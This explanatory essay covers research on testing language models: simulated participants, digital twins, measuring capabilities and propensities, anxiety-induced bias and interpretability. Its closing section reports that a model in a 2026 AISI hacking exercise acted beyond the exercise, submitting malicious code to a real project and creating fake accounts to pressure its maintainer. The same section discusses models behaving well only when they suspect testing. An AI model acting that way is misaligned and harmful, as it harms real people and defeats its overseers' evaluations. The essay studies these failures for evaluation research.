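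Language models can also miss changes in meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts and changed a few words, or sometimes only one letter, in each. They had 374 people rate either the original or the reworded descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models, including Centaur and a small version of GPT-4, rated both sets.

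| Original and reworded act | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut / running on the course in a marathon, in order to win | −2.51 / 1.22 | −3.80 / −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

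Across all 30 items, the average change was 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4 and 1.25 for Centaur. Schröder and colleagues advise psychologists not to use LLMs as participants, but they accept them for pilot testing and for refining materials. Their own results are a reason for caution even there, because researchers often run a pilot to find out whether a question's wording matters, and on most of these items GPT-4's answers would have suggested that it didn't. Some of the rewordings are deliberately odd, such as one involving an elderly mosquito, and newer models may handle them better.

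### Adding simulated answers to human ones

When a study includes real participants, their answers can correct the model's errors. Hullman and colleagues describe a method for this called prediction-powered inference. The researcher collects answers from some people and has the model predict the answers of those same people. The model then predicts the answers of many more people from the same population, whom nobody has asked. The estimate of the average answer is

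human average − λ × (average prediction for the people asked − average prediction for the others).

Suppose 100 people rate a policy at 5.0 on average, and the model predicts 6.0 for them and 6.2 for 10,000 others. The model is one point too high for the people asked. If it is equally far off for the others, subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the error. The remaining difference suggests that the 100 people liked the policy slightly less than the population does. The number λ sets how much weight the model gets, and the researcher tunes it to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ = 1, the estimate is 5.0 − (6.0 − 6.2) = 5.2. If the predictions are useless, λ should be close to 0, so the estimate stays close to the human average.

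The method is sound, but the gains so far are small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data gave estimates at most as precise as those from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. Better models would help, but only up to a point, because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Researchers also need enough participants to measure the model's errors, and that may be enough to run the study without the model. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) offer software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and model predictions.

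### Leaving people out

Hullman and colleagues set two conditions for replacing human participants with a language model. The model must not have been trained on the study's materials or similar ones. Using the model's answers instead of people's must also not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate, and even small errors in those answers can change it.

Suppose researchers want to know whether supporters of two parties give different amounts to charity. A model that guesses slightly too high for one party and slightly too low for the other could be close for every person and exactly right on average, but still get the difference between the parties wrong. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled data with 90 per cent accuracy, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals from the analysis contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. To rule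 out such errors, researchers would need the human data that the model was supposed to replace.

They count the tests of Centaur as what they call heuristic validation, which treats a good match in some experiments as a reason to expect one in others. The reworded items show how this can fail. Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original items and 0.61 on the reworded ones. GPT-4 scored lower on the reworded items, at 0.53, but Llama without fine-tuning reached 0.64, so there is no sign that training on human choices helped. Thirty moral judgements are a narrow test, but like the digit-memory result, they are evidence against the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment.

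Replacing particular people is even harder. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built "digital twins" by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to 500 questions. They then ran 19 studies on both the people and their twins. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the people's answers. The twins were no better at estimating the population's average answer than simulated people based only on demographic details. The researchers calculated that the twins' estimates were about as accurate as a survey of ten people.

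The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the team found the twins "hyper-rational" compared with the participants. That is a serious fault for psychologists, because much of their work is about how people depart from perfect rationality. Centaur should do better here because it was trained on people's real choices, including their mistakes. In the spaceship task, Binz and colleagues found that its simulated players varied much as people do, with some acting from habit, some planning ahead and others mixing the two. But when Peng and colleagues tried basing their twins on Centaur, they found its performance "overall not satisfactory". They suggested that the cause might be the underlying Llama model, their own formatting or the unfamiliar kind of task, and left a thorough investigation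 for later.

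## What can behavioural tests tell us about how an AI system works and whether it is safe?

Researchers could judge the digital twins by comparing their answers with real people's, but they have no known answers to check against when they ask how a model works or whether it is safe. A behavioural test shows only how a model responds to inputs, and the same response can have several causes.

Hagendorff and colleagues admit that much of machine psychology has handled contamination badly. Many studies copied prompts word for word from published experiments, so contamination may explain their results. They recommend keeping the structure of a task but changing its wording, characters and order, or having a program generate new tasks, as Binz and Schulz did for GPT-3. Rewording only partly helps, because a model trained on hundreds of discussions of the Linda problem might still recognise a reworded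 version.

A result from a handful of prompts may also be due to their particular wording, as GPT-3's trouble with the reordered cards suggests. The review recommends using large sets of systematically varied prompts. Because LLMs tend to favour whatever comes near the end of a prompt, it also recommends asking each question with the answers in every order. A behaviour that persists across these variations still needs a control, which Liu and Ding tried to provide by changing the instructions.

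Failures also need careful interpretation, because a model can have an ability and still fail a test of it. The game studies, for example, did not let the models reason before answering. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest letting the model reason first and then give its final answer after a fixed marker, so that a program can still score the answer.

They are also wary of asking a model about itself, which is the easiest method. Answers about personality or morality change with the prompt, so the review treats them as facts about a model with a particular prompt rather than the model in general.

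### Why an average score is not a measurement

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that even a test that avoids all these problems will usually fail to measure what people want to know. Schulz is the last of the paper's five authors.

Their argument starts from the fragility of a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile even though it isn't breaking, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. Philosophers call this a disposition, a property that concerns what would happen under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur.

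Voudouris and colleagues say that capabilities and propensities are dispositions too. A capability is what a system can do, and it shows in how performance changes as a task gets harder. A propensity is what it tends to do, and it shows in how behaviour changes with incentives, such as a user's moral justification for a harmful request or a hint that someone is monitoring the conversation.

Dispositions also have causes. The material of the glass and the force of the blow together make it break, so a tester keeps the glass the same, varies the force and records how often glasses of that kind break. For an AI system, the quantity to estimate is

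p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v, given the conditions π and the system's own properties θ. The measurement is the whole relationship between conditions and behaviour. An average score reduces it to one number, which depends on the conditions the test's designers happened to include.

In an invented example, Model A misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases, however much pressure a user applies. Model B never misbehaves under low pressure but does so in 40 per cent of cases under high pressure.

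| Share of high-pressure cases in the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| One quarter | 10% | 10% |
| Half | 10% | 20% |
| All | 10% | 40% |

Neither model changes from row to row. The models look equally safe when a quarter of the test cases are high-pressure, and B looks perfect when none are.

An average is still useful to a company that knows what conditions its model will face. If a quarter of its users apply high pressure, the company can expect either model to misbehave in 10 per cent of cases. But that share may change, and someone who wants B to misbehave can apply high pressure every time.

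Voudouris and colleagues make a similar complaint about red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a system misbehave. They argue that it can prove a failure is possible, but doesn't show how likely the failure is under other conditions or how small a change would cause it.

More sophisticated statistics do not automatically solve the problem. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, gives each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

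exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

A system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and one more unit of ability raises this to 73 per cent. AI researchers usually estimate both ability and difficulty from the same table of successes and failures. A "difficult" question is then just one that many systems failed, and the estimates can shift when somebody adds a new model to the table. One example that Voudouris and colleagues cite is metabench, a 2024 benchmark that Schulz and two of his co-authors on the paper helped to create.

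### What a proper measurement would require

Voudouris and colleagues set out four steps:

1. Define the system. A bare model and the same model with filters and tools can behave differently, just as a glass in a padded box is harder to break.
2. State which conditions should cause the behaviour to change.
3. Put those conditions on a scale before the test, without using the system's own results. For arithmetic, the scale could be the number of steps or digits.
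4. Vary the conditions, repeat each test and estimate how the probability of the behaviour changes.

These steps would immediately separate models A and B. They are harder to carry out when the behaviour is less clear-cut than an answer to a sum. The paper's example of a propensity is honesty under pressure, but it proposes to count how often a system gives forbidden advice. A system can give forbidden advice honestly, so this count would measure compliance with harmful requests rather than honesty.

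Another objection is that behavioural testing can require too many runs. Five conditions at four levels each give 1,024 combinations, and running each one 100 times would take 102,400 tests. Even if a combination produced no misbehaviour in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. Statistical models can reduce the number of tests by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly between neighbouring conditions, but they could then miss the sudden jumps that a safety tester would want to find.

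*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) illustrates the work involved in measuring propensities. Its predecessor had scales for only four, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. For each test item, researchers must specify the range of a propensity that would lead to the desired response. They then use system prompts to push a model up or down a scale from −3 to +3 and estimate its position from its answers. Taking propensities into account made a difference on benchmarks where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text.

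Tests cannot cover a condition that nobody has thought of. Voudouris and colleagues accept that there is no mature theory of which conditions matter for AI systems, and call their proposal a scaffold, not a finished method. They hope each round of testing will improve the list of conditions, much as early work on thermometers made progress despite mistaken theories of heat.

They also want to predict behaviour in situations too dangerous to test by extrapolating from harmless tasks with a similar structure. They compare this with estimating a material's strength without pushing it to catastrophic failure. The comparison is too optimistic, because engineers normally measure tensile strength by pulling samples until they break, and gentler methods rely on data from such tests. Comparable data may not exist for the most dangerous AI behaviour.

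### Anxious prompts and biased answers

Schulz's group had varied conditions in this way several years earlier. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) studied how emotional text in a prompt affects a model's later answers. The first version concentrated on GPT-3.5, and a later one covered twelve LLMs.

The researchers used a standard anxiety questionnaire with 21 statements, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", and four possible answers from "almost never" to "almost always". They tried all 24 orders of the answers and a reworded version of every statement. Only six of the twelve models answered consistently enough to keep. GPT-3.5 was one of them, but the correlation between its answers to the original and reworded statements was 0.57, not far above the cut-off of 0.5.

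They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write texts of about 100 words, either about something that made them feel anxious or about a fact they knew, and placed one of these texts before each statement. All six models gave more anxious answers after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. This doesn't show that the models felt anything, since a model that only continued the tone of its prompt would do the same.

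The more important test was whether the texts changed other behaviour. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model is asked who was not comfortable using the phone. The question doesn't give enough information to tell, so the researchers counted naming either person as a biased answer. They used 30 questions in each of five categories, such as age, gender and nationality, and 40 anxious texts of different strengths.

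Adding any text made biased answers more likely. With the anxiety score held constant, the reported coefficients mean that anxious texts multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 compared with no text, and neutral texts, such as one about the invention of the chocolate chip cookie, multiplied them by about 2.0. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores also produced somewhat more bias (coefficient 0.08, p = 0.02). The relationship appeared in four of the six models, including GPT-3.5, but not in GPT-4 or Claude 1. GPT-4's developers had accidentally included the bias questions in its training data, and Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected the same of Claude 1.

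The study is good evidence that context can change how biased a model's answers are, but weaker evidence that anxiety causes the change. It also falls short of the standard Schulz and his colleagues set in 2026, because the researchers measured the strength of each text by the model's own questionnaire answers instead of a scale that did not depend on the model.

Schulz also helped with a follow-up on GPT-4, *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. In it, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues found that traumatic stories raised the model's reported anxiety and that mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to its original level.

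### Looking inside the model

Schulz's group has also looked inside open models to choose between rival explanations of a model's behaviour. Researchers can record and change the internal activity of these models.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, asked how Llama 3 70B learns from rewards within a prompt. One candidate was temporal difference learning, a method in which a learner corrects its expectations after every step. The correction depends on an error:

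error = reward + γ × value of the best next option − value expected before.

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a player expected a move to be worth 2. The move brings no reward but leads to a position whose best option is worth 5. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and the player raises its estimate of the move by a fraction of this error. Neuroscientists have linked such errors to dopamine in animals.

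Llama played a game in which the first choice earned no reward but determined which rewards were available next. A temporal difference learning model predicted Llama's choices better than a model that learned only from immediate rewards (2,729 against 2,864 on a measure where lower is better). A purely behavioural study could not have gone beyond this comparison, even though some other process might have produced the same choices.

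The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature's activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the error that a temporal difference learner would have made. When they switched this feature off, Llama played significantly worse and less like such a learner. Switching off the feature least related to the error did not make Llama's choices less like the learner's.

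This is stronger evidence than the choices alone, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed as the theory predicted. The comparison could have been stricter, since a feature unrelated to the error may have little effect in the game anyway. Demircan and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied one model, trained separate autoencoders for each task and do not know how Llama computes the error.

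People break a stream of sights or sounds into familiar chunks. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) drew on this idea to look for chunks in a network's activity. They recorded the activity of a smaller Llama 3 model each time it read a word such as "cheese", averaged the recordings and kept the units that varied little between occurrences. They could use the resulting pattern to detect the word in new text. Inserting the pattern while the model read an unrelated prompt pushed the output towards cheese, and setting those units to zero could make the model avoid the word.

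The method also found a more abstract pattern from 20 stories in which somebody goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. The pattern helped to distinguish new stories of this type from others. This version requires researchers to know what they are looking for. Wu and colleagues also developed a version that finds recurring patterns without labels, but people then have to work out what the patterns mean.

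Voudouris and colleagues point out that measuring a disposition doesn't require knowing the mechanism behind it, just as a tester can find the force that breaks a glass without knowing why it breaks. That is true within the range of conditions tested, but knowing the mechanism would give a reason to trust predictions beyond that range. The group's studies of models' internals are still far from providing such a reason for predictions about safety, since they concern rewards in simple games, words and story structure, not deception or sabotage.

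### Safety testing in 2026

Schulz does not give his own position on catastrophic risk, alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) or AI regulation in any of the interviews, talks and papers consulted. His co-written papers come closest when they discuss testing. The machine psychology review suggests that giving successive models the same tests could help safety researchers predict what later ones will do. The safety findings that follow come from other researchers, not Schulz, but they involve the same measurement problems.

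In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

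*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Anyone who tested it only by asking would have thought it safer than it was. The result also shows why capability and propensity need separate tests, because the model could recognise the harm and still tended to cause it.

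Mythos 5 also frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence despite this reasoning. That seems right, because the model also attacked where it had described the people as real.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look safer than it is. If model B misbehaved when it believed nobody was watching, instead of when a user applied pressure, it would pass every test that it recognised as a test. Voudouris and colleagues include hints of monitoring among the conditions to vary, but testers can't be sure that the model believes the hints.

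According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Either could produce good behaviour in the test, so the test result alone can't show which explanation is right. An intervention like the one on Llama might help if researchers could find the activity that tracks a model's suspicion that it is being tested, switch that activity off and see whether the good behaviour remains.
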